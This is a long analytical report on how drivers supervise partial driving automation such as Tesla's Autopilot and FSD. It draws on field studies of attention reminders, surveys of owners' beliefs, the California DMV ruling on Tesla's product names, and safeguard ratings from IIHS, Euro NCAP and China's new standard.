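*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) shows the same pattern in more detail. The study gave 14 people who had never used partial automation a 2020 Tesla Model 3 each for a month. Together they drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot, an earlier Tesla system than FSD. At the time, Autopilot judged attention only by whether the driver was applying force to the steering wheel. If it detected no force, it showed a silent message and a flashing blue light, usually for up to 15 seconds. If the driver still applied no force, it beeped once, then twice, and finally sounded a continuous tone while the car slowed down. A driver who reached this last stage could not use Autopilot again on that trip.

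The drivers received 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles, and all but 72 ended at the silent stage. Between the first week and the fourth, silent reminders rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while reminders that went beyond the silent stage fell from 4.2 to 1.5. In the seconds around the silent reminders, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share they spent looking away from both the road and the display rose by 9 points. After responding to a reminder, drivers took their hands off again about a second sooner.

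Mueller and colleagues concluded that drivers had learned how long they could do something else before the first beep. This suggests that reminders don't produce continuous attention. The safeguards still seem useful to designers, because long lapses became rarer and drivers evidently responded to the threat of losing the system. Only one of the 16 lockouts came in the fourth week. A single driver accounted for 12 of the 16, so a few people may need much stricter safeguards than everyone else, which the average doesn't show.

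The reminders were a crude measure of attention. In about half of the silent reminders, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it firmly enough for the sensor to detect. On 126 occasions, drivers triggered the sensor with a knee or another part of the body. Because the message also appeared on the central screen, drivers looked at the road less during a silent reminder (56 percent of the time) than just before it (77 percent).

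The researchers coded only the video around reminders, so they could not say how attention changed over whole trips. The sample was small and included only two women, and the study had no days without automation for comparison. Tesla has since added camera monitoring, so the timings no longer apply, although drivers could learn the limits of a camera in the same way. The chair of the NTSB nevertheless referred to the study at the board's meeting on the fatal BlueCruise crashes, according to *April Updates on AgeLab Driving Research* (Wu, 2026).

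### Glances and takeovers

Another MIT study examined 290 occasions when Tesla owners switched off Autopilot on a highway without any emergency. According to the summary quoted by Electrek, drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time with Autopilot on than with it off. CleanTechnica's *MIT study on Tesla Autopilot users highlights eye patterns* (2021) objected to headlines that called these drivers inattentive. The objection is partly fair, because many of the extra glances went to the central screen, which shows the car's speed and the state of the automation as well as the music. Mueller's coders could not reliably tell which of these displays a driver was looking at.

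*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses a much larger collection, with 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. The recordings came from cars running openpilot, add-on software that can either drive the car or just record what the factory system does. After removing turns, lane changes and stops at lights, the researchers analysed the remaining 6,206 takeovers.

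In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. Wang and Zhou tracked the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5 percent of these cases, this time fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before.

Some of this result follows from the arithmetic of braking. With a gap *s* and a closing speed *c*, the time to collision starts to rise only when the car brakes harder than the vehicle ahead by more than *c*²/*s*. At a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the difference must exceed 3.3 m/s², which takes fairly firm braking and a moment to build up. A person driving manually would probably produce a similar dip when braking for slow traffic, but the 78.5 percent comes without a figure for manual driving to compare it with.

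The most serious cases are more informative about supervision. Among 749 takeovers that the researchers reviewed as safety-critical, 323 involved a rapid approach to a vehicle ahead. In 40 percent of those, the time to collision fell below two seconds after the takeover. In about 30 percent, a vehicle plainly visible on the video was missing from the car's recorded signals, appeared in them late or did not match them. These drivers acted, but a collection of takeovers leaves out any error to which nobody reacted, and this one has no record of where drivers were looking. People who install openpilot may also be more practised supervisors than the average owner.

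### Tesla's attention figures

Tesla's European safety case contains attention data on a larger scale than any university can collect. Tesla wrote it partly to win permission for FSD to start a lane change even when the monitoring system has detected a distracted driver, so it counted how often that system had issued a warning in the seven seconds before a lane change. Over two months in late 2025, this happened in 2.5 percent of 513 million lane changes in North America. About a quarter of those cases included a request to look at the road, and the rest included only requests to put hands on the wheel.

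Tesla describes such distraction as rare, but 2.5 percent is not obviously low for a period of only seven seconds. If warnings were equally common throughout a drive, that rate would mean roughly 13 an hour. Mueller's drivers received about 19 an hour, assuming an average speed of 60 mph, though the comparison is loose because the two monitoring systems work differently.

A larger problem is that the figure counts warnings from Tesla's own monitoring system, which appear only when a driver has been inattentive, by Tesla's definition, for long enough to be detected. Tesla could lower the figure by letting drivers look away for longer, and a competitor with stricter monitoring would report a higher one. To show that drivers were attentive in the other 97.5 percent of lane changes, independent researchers would have to review a sample of cabin video and count the lapses that brought no warning.

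The same difficulty affects the figures on fatigue. Tesla's monitoring system recorded 701 fatigue events in 1.6 million highway miles with FSD and 2,744 in 2.1 million miles of manual driving. The rate was 67 percent lower with FSD, at 0.44 events per 1,000 miles compared with 1.34. Driving with assistance may be less tiring, but the system may also miss more fatigue when FSD is on. Tesla says its drowsiness alerts respond to "fatigued driving patterns". If the software takes account of how the car is moving, such as drifting within the lane, a sleepy driver will be harder to detect while FSD is steering.

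The comparison also does not adjust for time of day, so it would favour FSD if tired people driving home at night tended to drive manually. The FSD miles in the comparison are only about 0.1 percent of those that Tesla recorded on North American highways in the first ten months of 2025, so the result depends heavily on how Tesla selected them. The Utah coders, who looked for yawns and heavy eyelids, found no such advantage for automation.

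In its European lane-change study, Tesla compared 16,013 lane changes with FSD and 12,294 manual ones, all in its own engineering cars. The monitoring camera recorded where drivers looked during the five seconds before the car crossed the line. Before moving left, 92.4 percent made at least one safety check with FSD, against 90.7 percent when driving manually. For moves to the right, the figures were 91.8 and 81.4 percent.

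This study at least includes a comparison with manual driving, but its drivers were company operators whose job is to watch the system, and Tesla had trained them to use FSD with as little input as possible. Tesla says that demonstration drives with people who were not trained safety drivers gave consistent results. The definition of a check is also generous. It includes a look at the car's screen as well as at a mirror or side window, so a driver who looked only at the screen would count as having checked, even with a motorcycle alongside.

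An independent study supports the main finding. Llaneras, Glaser and Glaser (2024), in *Do Drivers Pay Attention during Highway-Based Automated Lane Changes*, lent 12 people a car with Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free system, for ten days around Washington, D.C. The drivers experienced 698 attempted lane changes, most of which the car began by itself. They checked a mirror or looked over their shoulder in nearly all completed lane changes, and the number and length of these glances did not differ significantly from those in manual driving.

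Drivers therefore seem to watch when the car is about to do something noticeable. They can see the indicator and feel the sideways movement of a lane change, but the car gives no signal when its sensors have missed a stopped vehicle. Good attention before lane changes is therefore weak evidence of attention during an uneventful half hour in one lane. Tesla's figures include city streets, where a warning preceded 2.8 percent of lane changes, compared with 2.2 percent on highways. But the Volvo, Utah and Super Cruise studies covered mainly or only motorways, so there is little independent evidence about how owners supervise a system that turns at junctions.

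### Whether looking away predicts crashes when the car steers

These measures matter only as far as they predict crashes. Reagan and colleagues note that studies of manual driving have repeatedly linked tasks that need the eyes and hands to higher crash risk. But a manual driver who looks down at a phone may drift out of the lane or fail to brake when traffic slows. Partial automation handles most of these situations, so the same glance should be less dangerous. Reagan and colleagues accept this reasoning but caution that "it remains to be demonstrated".

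In the last two weeks of the Volvo study, group C spent 33.7 percent of its time on distracting tasks with Pilot Assist and 18.7 percent without it. If crash risk depends on the total time spent distracted, assistance would have to make each distracted minute about 45 percent less dangerous to offset the increase. That does not seem impossible for a system that keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead. If automation adds little distraction, as the Utah result suggests, almost any protection would be a net gain.

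The length of each lapse could change this calculation. In group C, the average spell of phone or screen use lasted about 24 seconds with Pilot Assist and about 10 seconds in manual driving. At 70 mph, a car travels about 750 metres in 24 seconds. Drivers probably look up several times during such a spell, but a driver who does not could miss a hazard from the moment it comes into view until the collision. Lane centring greatly reduces the danger of drifting, but it does not stop the car from hitting a stationary lorry that the sensors have missed.

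Experiments show that some danger remains. Reagan and colleagues cite a study by Schwarz and colleagues in which drivers were told to watch for a failure of the automation, but took up distracting tasks and then did not recover when it failed. On the Swedish test track, some drivers crashed even while looking straight ahead, so watching the road may protect drivers less than it does in manual driving. Neither experiment shows how often such failures happen on the road. The IIHS comparison found no drop in crashes from partial automation, which could mean that the protection it offers and the distraction it causes cancel out, or that both effects are small.

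Field studies are at present too small to settle the matter. Tesla reports about 31 activations of automatic emergency braking per million highway miles with FSD. At that rate, the 12,161 miles in the Autopilot study would include fewer than one activation on average, and crashes are rarer still.

Tesla has driving data from enough miles to test whether warnings are more common before collisions. It already counts warnings in the seven seconds before lane changes, so it could do the same for collisions and compare the result with ordinary driving on similar roads at similar speeds. If warnings were no more common before collisions, the case for using them as a measure of safety would be seriously weakened. If they were ten times as common, Tesla's critics would have evidence from its own system of a link between inattention and crashes, which they now have to infer from manual driving.

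## What drivers and the public believe, and the dispute over product names

Cameras record where drivers look but not what they think the car can do, so researchers have to ask. Owners of a system give different answers from people who know only its name.

### What owners think their system can do

Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed regular users of three partial automation systems by phone and online: General Motors' Super Cruise (200 people), Nissan's ProPILOT Assist (202) and Tesla's Autopilot (202). In the Super Cruise group, 53 percent said they were comfortable treating their system as self-driving, compared with 42 percent of the Autopilot group and 12 percent of the ProPILOT group. Users in every group also said they were more likely to do other things, such as eating or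 texting, with the system on than when driving unassisted.

With about 200 people in each group, the gap between Super Cruise and Autopilot is only a little larger than chance could explain, but the gap between either of them and ProPILOT is much too large to be due to chance.

*Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), the IIHS announcement of the results, points to design and marketing. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its television advertisements showed drivers patting their laps and clapping along to a song. ProPILOT required hands on the wheel. It also kept lane centring on when the driver steered a little, while the other two systems switched it off or suspended it. The IIHS argues for ProPILOT's approach to steering in *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers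 engaged*.

The owners differed too. Most Super Cruise and Autopilot users were men, while ProPILOT users were split about evenly between men and women. People also choose their cars, and someone who wants the car to do the driving has a reason to pick a hands-free system. The survey can't separate these causes.

Judging a system by what its owners believe can also give a different result from judging it by its safeguards. ProPILOT owners had the most realistic view of their system, but ProPILOT was the only one of the three systems without a lockout, a feature that disables the system after repeated inattention. Many ProPILOT users said they had never received an attention reminder.

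About 40 percent of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said their system had switched off and would not restart. Some of these regular users had mistaken a temporary suspension for a lockout, a form of mode confusion. Most users who had received reminders found them helpful, and after researchers explained the purpose of lockouts, most respondents said lockouts would make them feel safer. Carmakers may therefore have less reason to fear strict safeguards than they think.

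In November 2016, after German regulators called the name Autopilot misleading, Tesla published a much more favourable survey, an online poll of German owners by the firm puls Marktforschung. *Tesla to Germany* (Korosec, 2016) reports Tesla's finding that 98 percent understood what Autopilot does and where its limits are. The poll differs from the IIHS survey in date, country and sponsor, but the two results need not conflict. An owner may know that the manual requires constant supervision and still feel comfortable not supervising. If many of the 42 percent are like that, reminding them of the rule will do little.

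Drivers' reports of their own behaviour are also imperfect evidence. The IIHS's respondents reported doing more secondary tasks with automation on, but the Utah field study found no significant increase compared with days without it. The respondents may have been recalling the quiet stretches of road where they used the system, and they might have picked up a phone there anyway.

### What a name suggests

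An earlier IIHS survey, reported in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), tried to isolate the effect of a system's name. Researchers gave more than 2,000 drivers the names of two systems, picked at random from five, and asked which behaviours would be safe while using them, without mentioning the makes of car or describing what the systems did. Of those asked about Autopilot, 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 percent or less for each of the other names. Six percent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3 percent for the others.

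The table sets these answers beside those of the owners.

| System | Hands-free driving allowed at the time | Drivers who inferred from the name that hands-off was safe | Owners comfortable treating it as self-driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Cruise | Yes | 33% or less | 53% |
| Autopilot | No | 48% | 42% |
| ProPILOT Assist | No | 33% or less | 12% |

Owners probably learned more from what the car allowed them to do than from its name. Super Cruise owners were the most relaxed, although most strangers had not thought the name meant hands-free driving. If names were the main influence on owners, Autopilot should come first in both columns.

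InsideEVs' *IIHS* raised a related objection when the names survey came out, arguing that much of the misunderstanding came from people who had never used such a system and that drivers learn its limits by using it. Beggiato and Krems's simulator study partly supports this, but 42 percent of Autopilot's regular users still gave the worrying answer.

The survey also may not have measured the effect of the name alone. By 2019 Autopilot had been in the news for years, so many respondents probably knew that it was Tesla's and had seen reports of people misusing it. Their answers would then partly reflect its reputation, which a new name would not immediately change.

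The difference over naps is small but deserves attention. Roughly 800 people judged each name, so 6 percent is about 50 people. Most of them would presumably never sleep at the wheel, but a few extreme users may account for much of the danger, just as a few drivers accounted for most of the lockouts in the month-long Tesla study.

### A wary public and overconfident owners

The American motoring club AAA polls drivers every year about fully self-driving vehicles. In the 2025 poll, 13 percent of US drivers said they would trust riding in one, up from 9 percent a year earlier, while about six in ten were afraid to do so (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*).

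These polls found both fear and misplaced trust. In 2023, 68 percent of respondents were afraid of self-driving vehicles, and 22 percent expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to drive the car without supervision, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. The two groups may not overlap, since they add up to only 90 percent. Another AAA poll suggests that trust and mistaken beliefs are linked. Millennials were twice as likely as baby boomers to say they would trust a car to drive itself (12 percent versus 6) and about twice as likely to believe, wrongly, that they could buy a car that drives while they sleep (15 percent versus 7).

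When surveys ask about "self-driving cars", respondents have to imagine the technology. *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), from AAA's research charity, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, avoids this by showing people a video about the levels of automation before asking how much they would trust each one to avoid a crash. The foundation surveyed about 2,000 licensed drivers a year. Trust in Level 2 rose over the period, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. In 2025, 81 percent were very or extremely concerned that Level 5 technology might malfunction, compared with 47 percent for Level 2.

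A subset of 316 drivers answered near the start and again near the end of the period. Of those who first preferred Level 5, 57 percent later chose a lower level. Some of that is inevitable, because people who start at the top of a scale can only move down. But combining all the moves in the foundation's figures shows that preferences did shift towards the middle. The share preferring Level 2 rose from 24 to about 32 percent, while the combined share for Levels 4 and 5 fell from 34 to about 25 percent.

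It is hard to say whether the rise in trust is good news. Drivers may trust Level 2 because they expect to stay in charge, which is what the system requires. They may also believe it prevents crashes, but Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, found no convincing evidence that it does. Concern that drivers will rely on Level 2 too much fell along with every other concern about it, although 44 percent were still strongly concerned about this in 2025. The answers don't show whether drivers have become better informed or only more used to the technology.

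Opinion of Tesla's system is harsher. In an August 2025 survey of more than 8,000 US consumers, nearly half said FSD should be illegal, Quartz reported. CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Is Deeply Unpopular, Survey Shows* (2025) adds that FSD made 35 percent of respondents less likely to buy a Tesla and 14 percent more likely. Most respondents had presumably never used FSD, and their opinions of Elon Musk may have affected their answers.

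Public fear and owners' overconfidence need different remedies. If a system really is safe, a fearful public needs trustworthy evidence of that, while overconfident owners need a car that makes its limits obvious and requires their attention. A campaign aimed at one group can harm the other. For example, owners also read the good crash figures published to reassure the public. The US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal argued in a letter to NHTSA, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), that misleading safety statistics can encourage drivers to rely on FSD too much. Even accurate figures could have that effect if owners take a low crash rate achieved with supervision as a reason to stop supervising. Conversely, publicity about crashes could lead drivers to switch off all their assistance features, including emergency braking.

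### The California case

In California, a dispute about what people understand became a legal case. NHTSA has no authority over car advertising, but the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can penalise a manufacturer that advertises a vehicle as autonomous when it is not (Los Angeles Times, 2021). A Munich court had already ordered Tesla's German subsidiary in July 2020 to stop using phrases such as "full potential for autonomous driving".

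The California DMV began investigating Tesla in 2021 and in November 2023 filed accusations against the company's licences to make and sell cars in the state. According to *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (California DMV, 2025), the DMV objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a statement on Tesla's website that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not do this when Tesla published the statement, and they still can't.

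The agency relied on consumer-protection law, the state's vehicle code and a newer statute on how companies may name such features. It argued that a disclaimer in the small print does not correct a prominent name that implies the car can do more than it can, according to Law Commentary's *Tesla Faces License Suspension in California for Allegedly Misleading Autopilot Ads*. The main question was therefore how a buyer would understand the words.

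The DMV planned to call two witnesses, neither of them an expert on surveys. One was the officer who had investigated the advertising. The other, Electrek (2025) reported, was Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor on the SAE committee for automated driving, who was to testify about the field's terminology. The polling evidence came from Tesla, whose own poll found roughly a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*.

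A third is a large share to be partly confused about a product whose safety depends on the user knowing what to do. Tesla has told investors that FSD has 1.1 million subscribers, and if the same proportion applied to them, more than 350,000 would be partly confused. Tesla could reply that two thirds were not confused, and that partial confusion may be harmless.

Administrative law judge Juliet Cox heard the case over five days in July 2025. She concluded that a reasonable consumer would likely believe that a car with Full Self-Driving Capability could travel safely without a driver's "constant, undivided attention", as quoted in Guessing Headlights' *Tesla faces a 90-day Ultimatum in California*. She found this belief technically and legally wrong, and called the name "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual".

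She objected to "Autopilot" for a different reason, writing that the name followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers. A defender could call the name accurate because an aircraft's autopilot also needs a pilot, but the public may not know this. The names survey supports her on this point, though it did not cover "Full Self-Driving".

The DMV adopted her findings on 16 December 2025 but softened her proposed penalty, a 30-day suspension of both licences. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before it would suspend the licence to sell. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In January 2026 Tesla stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. In February the DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective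 Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that no suspension would follow.

### Tesla's defence and the place of the crash record

Tesla's defences had little to do with crashes. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023) reported Tesla's argument that the DMV had known about both names for years and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing. Tesla also claimed a right to free speech. Cox refused to dismiss the case in June 2024, according to WardsAuto. In a separate trial in Miami, reported in Insurance Journal's *Tesla to Fight California's Claim It Overhypes Autopilot* (2025), Tesla's lawyers said that remarks about cars driving without human involvement described the future, not the current technology, which is a weak defence of a name used for a product already on sale.

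After complying with the ruling, Tesla sued on 13 February 2026 to overturn it, saying the DMV had never proved that consumers were actually confused about whether the cars needed a driver. This is Tesla's best argument, because if the case is about beliefs, the obvious evidence is a measurement of beliefs, and the agency seems to have relied mainly on the meaning of the words. Tesla's own poll, if Electrek describes it correctly, provides some of that missing evidence, but it weakens Tesla's case.

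The DMV's published account of the decision cites no crash rate, and the legal question did not require one. Even if FSD with an attentive driver had half the crashes of manual driving, a name implying that the driver need not pay attention would be false and could undo some of the benefit. The finding of deception also does not show that FSD is dangerous, since a company can misdescribe a safe product.

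The DMV nevertheless defended its action on safety grounds, saying that companies that make false claims about what their vehicles can do "endanger lives". That argument requires evidence that the name changes what drivers believe, that the belief weakens their supervision, and that the weaker supervision causes crashes. The names survey supports the first step. On the second, Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, testified for the plaintiffs in Miami that statements like Tesla's can encourage complacency. The training experiment by Russell and colleagues also gives some support, but a generous description changed only what drivers did with their hands, not how fast they reacted to a surprise, so the last step remains unproven.

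Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reported that in October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian customers sue Tesla as a group over its self-driving claims. The court found no proof that the customers had all seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. It did not decide that the statement was true. The customers have since asked the full court to reconsider.

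### Whether teaching or renaming helps

Some drivers on the Swedish test track crashed despite accurate training. A second IIHS study from 2019 tested a shorter lesson. Half of its 80 volunteers received a brief orientation to the dashboard icons. All of them then watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes E-Class and said whether cruise control and lane centring were working and, if not, why.

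Most untrained people struggled to tell when lane centring was inactive, while many trained people could. But the trained group often could not explain why it had stopped, and most people in both groups were confused when the car ahead was too far away for the system to detect. The lesson had taught them to read a symbol, but not to understand the system's limits well enough to anticipate the next failure. They were also watching a screen with nothing else to do, whereas a driver would first have to notice the icon.

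None of these studies tested a compulsory quiz. A quiz could ensure that every owner had read about the system's main limits once, including those that ordinary driving rarely reveals, such as a cruise control that does not respond to stopped cars. It would not stop owners who know the rules and feel comfortable breaking them.

There is even less evidence on the effect of renaming. The DMV accepted "(Supervised)" as a sufficient correction, but its announcements include no data on whether the word changes what buyers believe or do. Comparing Tesla drivers before and after January 2026 would not settle the question, because Tesla also replaced the $8,000 one-off price for FSD with a $99 monthly subscription at that time. A comparison with Europe, where the new name is Tesla Assisted Driving, would have a similar problem because the roads and rules are different.

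Tesla could run a much better test by randomly assigning new subscribers one of two names for the same software and comparing how often the cabin camera recorded each group looking away. Judging by the results of Russell and colleagues, drivers given a more modest name would probably keep their hands on the wheel more in the first weeks. It is much less certain that the name would still matter after a year of trouble-free driving.

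## Tests that score driver monitoring and other safeguards

Engineers can build a car to notice when drivers stop watching the road, whatever the system's name leads those drivers to believe. To check this, a tester looks down, or holds something in both hands, and times the car's response. The test is fairly easy, takes days rather than years, and gives the manufacturer something definite to fix. But it measures the car and provides no direct evidence about the people who buy it.

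### The IIHS safeguard ratings

IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports results for 14 systems from nine carmakers. To test monitoring, engineers covered the lens of the cabin camera, hid the driver's face, looked down, and took their hands off the wheel. In cars that allow hands-free driving, they also held a foam block about the size of a phone. A system should refuse to start under any of these conditions and issue an alert if it is already running.

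The engineers then ignored the alerts. The car should warn the driver in two ways within 10 seconds, for example a sound and a message. It should add a third kind of warning or begin to slow down before 20 seconds, and it should be slowing by 35 seconds in any case. It should also call for help and lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip.

Two further sets of requirements have less to do with catching inattentive drivers. The first is meant to keep drivers involved. They should start or confirm every lane change, and lane centring should stay on when they steer a little within the lane. The second makes partial automation depend on proven protections, so the system should not start if the driver is unbelted or if emergency braking or lane-departure prevention is off.

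IIHS weights some areas more than others and combines them into a rating of good, acceptable, marginal or poor. No system was rated good; Lexus's Teammate was acceptable, one system each from GMC and Nissan was marginal, and the other 11 were poor. But in every area at least one system did well, so the institute's president, David Harkey, argued that the fixes already existed and that some needed only a software update.

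A system can monitor drivers well and still get a poor rating. Ford's BlueCruise met every requirement for reminders and nearly met those for monitoring, but drivers could use it with emergency braking switched off. General Motors' Super Cruise was the only system to meet all the emergency requirements. Its rating suffered because it changed lanes without driver input and switched off lane centring whenever the driver steered.

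The evidence for these requirements is uneven. The Delft simulator study gives some support to letting drivers steer along with the car. The lane-change rule is harder to defend, because Super Cruise drivers in the Washington field study still checked their mirrors before automatic lane changes. The emergency-braking rule has the best support, because the feature is known to prevent crashes, but few drivers switch it off.

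IIHS expected rapid improvement, but it does not appear to have published a second round of results. Its main award puts little pressure on carmakers to improve safeguards for partial automation. According to IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026), a car qualifies for the basic award through crash tests, headlights and pedestrian braking, with no requirement for these safeguards.

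### Euro NCAP's balance rule

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which publishes star ratings for new cars, has evaluated motorway assistance since 2018. Unlike the IIHS, it gives credit for how well the car drives as well as for how it treats the driver. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) sets out three scores, each out of 100:

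- Vehicle assistance covers speed control, steering, and responses to cars, motorcycles, cyclists and pedestrians.
- Driver engagement covers the system's name and advertising, its displays, driver monitoring, and whether the driver can steer along with it.
- Safety backup covers emergency braking, blocked sensors, and what the car does if the driver falls asleep or stops responding.

The total is not a simple sum:

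total = the lower of (vehicle assistance, driver engagement) + safety backup

A total of 160 earns the grade Very Good, 140 Good, 120 Moderate and 100 Entry.

The Tesla Model S shows the effect of this rule. Euro NCAP's *Tesla Model S Autopilot* (2025) gave the car 96.1 for vehicle assistance, including full marks for cruise control and steering, but only 30.9 for driver engagement. The Autopilot name and advertising suggested full automation. The car had a cabin camera but monitored attention only through the steering wheel, and the steering first resisted the driver's input and then switched off. The car scored 94.8 for safety backup, so its total was 30.9 + 94.8 = 125.7, a Moderate rating. If strong assistance could have made up for weak engagement, the total would have been 190.9, well into the Very Good range.

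Under the rule, strong safety backup can still make up for weak engagement. The MG ZS got 65 percent for the balanced score and 62 percent for backup, according to the table Carscoops published, and received the same grade as the Tesla, which got 30 and 94. A car with perfect backup needs only 20 points for engagement to reach Moderate. This is defensible if backup does prevent the crash when a driver misses a hazard, but the two cars present quite different risks, and a buyer who sees only the grade cannot tell them apart.

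Capping the score also relies on a guess about how drivers behave. Once assistance outscores engagement, further improvements in assistance don't affect the score. In the earlier formula, that would be right if *a* were about 1, so that drivers relaxed just enough to cancel each improvement in the software. The cap is too harsh on capable systems if drivers relax less than that, and too lenient if they relax more. Nobody has measured *a* well enough to say, and test points are only loosely related to errors per mile anyway.

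### What changed in 2026

The protocol now in force, version 1.2 of July 2026, examines monitoring more closely. A system that senses only force on the steering wheel gets no points for detecting hands. Most of the monitoring points depend on detecting distraction: a single long look away, repeated short glances, and phone use. Testing repeated glances matters because a test based on one long look away can miss a weakness like the one the NTSB found in Ford's timer.

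Manufacturers can also earn a bonus for locking the driver out of assisted driving for the rest of the journey after three distractions within 30 minutes. And a car with assisted driving must now score at least half marks for both monitoring and steering collaboration, or it loses all the driver-monitoring points in its main safety rating. With its 2025 scores, the Model S would have failed both requirements. This penalty may have more effect than the separate grade, which Tesla seems to have tolerated. autoevolution's *Tesla Autopilot Is Authoritarian, Gets Slammed by Euro NCAP* reproduces a 2020 result in which the Model 3 scored 36.5 for driver engagement, slightly more than the Model S five years later.

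The points for names are less convincing. A name gets 10 points if it contains "assist", 5 if it is neutral, and none if it contains "auto" or "pilot". Super Cruise would probably get more points than Autopilot, although Super Cruise owners were more comfortable treating their system as self-driving than Autopilot owners were. If the Model S system had been called something like Tesla Assisted Driving, its total would have risen to 135.7 without any change to the car, though its rating would still have been Moderate.

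### China's mandatory standard

These tests pressure manufacturers through publicity. China is turning similar requirements into law. Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reported on 2 July that the standard takes effect on 1 January 2027, and that 70 percent of new passenger cars in China already had combined driver assistance systems.

Public concern had grown after a crash on 29 March 2025, when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a barrier at roadworks on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three people. The car had been driving with its navigation-assisted system on. According to Xiaomi, it warned of an obstacle only seconds before the impact, and the driver had taken over before it hit.

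Work on the standard began in January 2024, before the crash. The drafting notes from China's automotive standards committee (全国汽车标准化技术委员会, *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》（征求意见稿）编制说明*, 2025) refer more generally to a series of accidents caused by the systems' limits and by drivers' misuse. The September 2025 draft addresses both causes. In one track test, the car must detect roadworks and avoid hitting anything, using emergency braking if necessary. The draft also sets deadlines for the system to respond to driver inattention, and the table compares these with the deadlines in the other two schemes.

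| | First alert when the driver looks away | If the driver does not respond | Lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | Within 10 seconds | Third kind of alert or slowing before 20 seconds; slowing by 35 | Rest of the trip |
| Euro NCAP, 2026 | 4.5 seconds at most, if the limit in manual driving is 3 | Emergency stop, scored under safety backup | Rest of the trip after three distractions in 30 minutes (bonus) |
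| China, 2025 draft | Within 5 seconds | Stronger alerts, then a controlled stop begins within about 23 seconds | Required; length not given in the notes |

The draft allows 5 seconds with hands off the wheel before the first alert, or 10 if the camera can confirm that the driver is watching the road. 陈 (2026), in *智驾新国标明年落地*, reports that the final version includes a warning after 10 seconds without hands on the wheel and a half-hour ban after three violations. Drivers must also complete training before they first use the system, and must confirm from time to time that they have read and understood the instructions, according to 太原新闻网's *组合驾驶辅助系统有了明确安全规范* (2026).

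The draft allows the system to resume speed control by itself if the driver brakes lightly, cutting the speed by no more than 30 km/h within two seconds. The committee didn't want every touch of the brake to switch the system off, because drivers might then put off braking. The Leeds simulator study, in which drivers saw hazards promptly but were slow to act, suggests this is a real problem.

The standard also calls for tests on public roads, which the draft sets at 72 hours for each type of road where the system works. These tests can expose clumsy driving but not rare errors. At an average of 50 mph, 72 hours is 3,600 miles. A system that made 10 dangerous errors per million miles would average about 0.04 errors over that distance.

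Carmakers had a large part in drafting the standard. Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026) lists Tesla, Xiaomi and BYD among the companies that helped write the text, and the committee received 1,764 comments from 64 organisations in mid-2025. Their involvement makes it more likely that carmakers can meet the rules, but it may also have weakened the rules.

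The European Union took a narrower step on 7 July 2026, when it began requiring all new cars to have a system that warns distracted drivers, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). The requirement applies to cars with or without partial automation.

### Whether a good score means fewer crashes

Neither the IIHS nor Euro NCAP has shown that cars with better safeguard scores crash less while the automation is on, and there seems to be no independent study that shows this. The first round of IIHS ratings could hardly support such a study, because 11 of the 14 systems were rated poor, leaving little variation to compare with crash rates. The cars also differed in price, owners and sensors, which could affect crash rates too.

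If good safeguards prevent a fifth of crashes, researchers would need data on about 350 crashes among cars with weak safeguards and 280 among cars with strong ones to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. All the crashes would have to occur with the system on, and the two groups would have to cover equal distances on similar roads. A software update that tightens monitoring on existing cars would allow a cleaner comparison because the car and usually the owner stay the same, but updates often change the driving software too.

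Researchers have shown that safeguards change behaviour. In the month-long Autopilot study, long lapses became rarer, though drivers also learned how long they could ignore a reminder. But a car could score full marks for monitoring and still not help drivers like those on the Swedish test track who crashed with their eyes on the road.

The deadlines limit what safeguards can do. At 70 mph a car covers about 140 metres in 4.5 seconds, 310 metres in 10 and more than a kilometre in 35. An alert after 10 seconds may wake a sleeping driver or end a long spell on the phone, but it will come too late to prevent many crashes into stopped vehicles. Any benefit probably comes mostly from preventing the longest lapses and discouraging the few drivers who misuse the system most.

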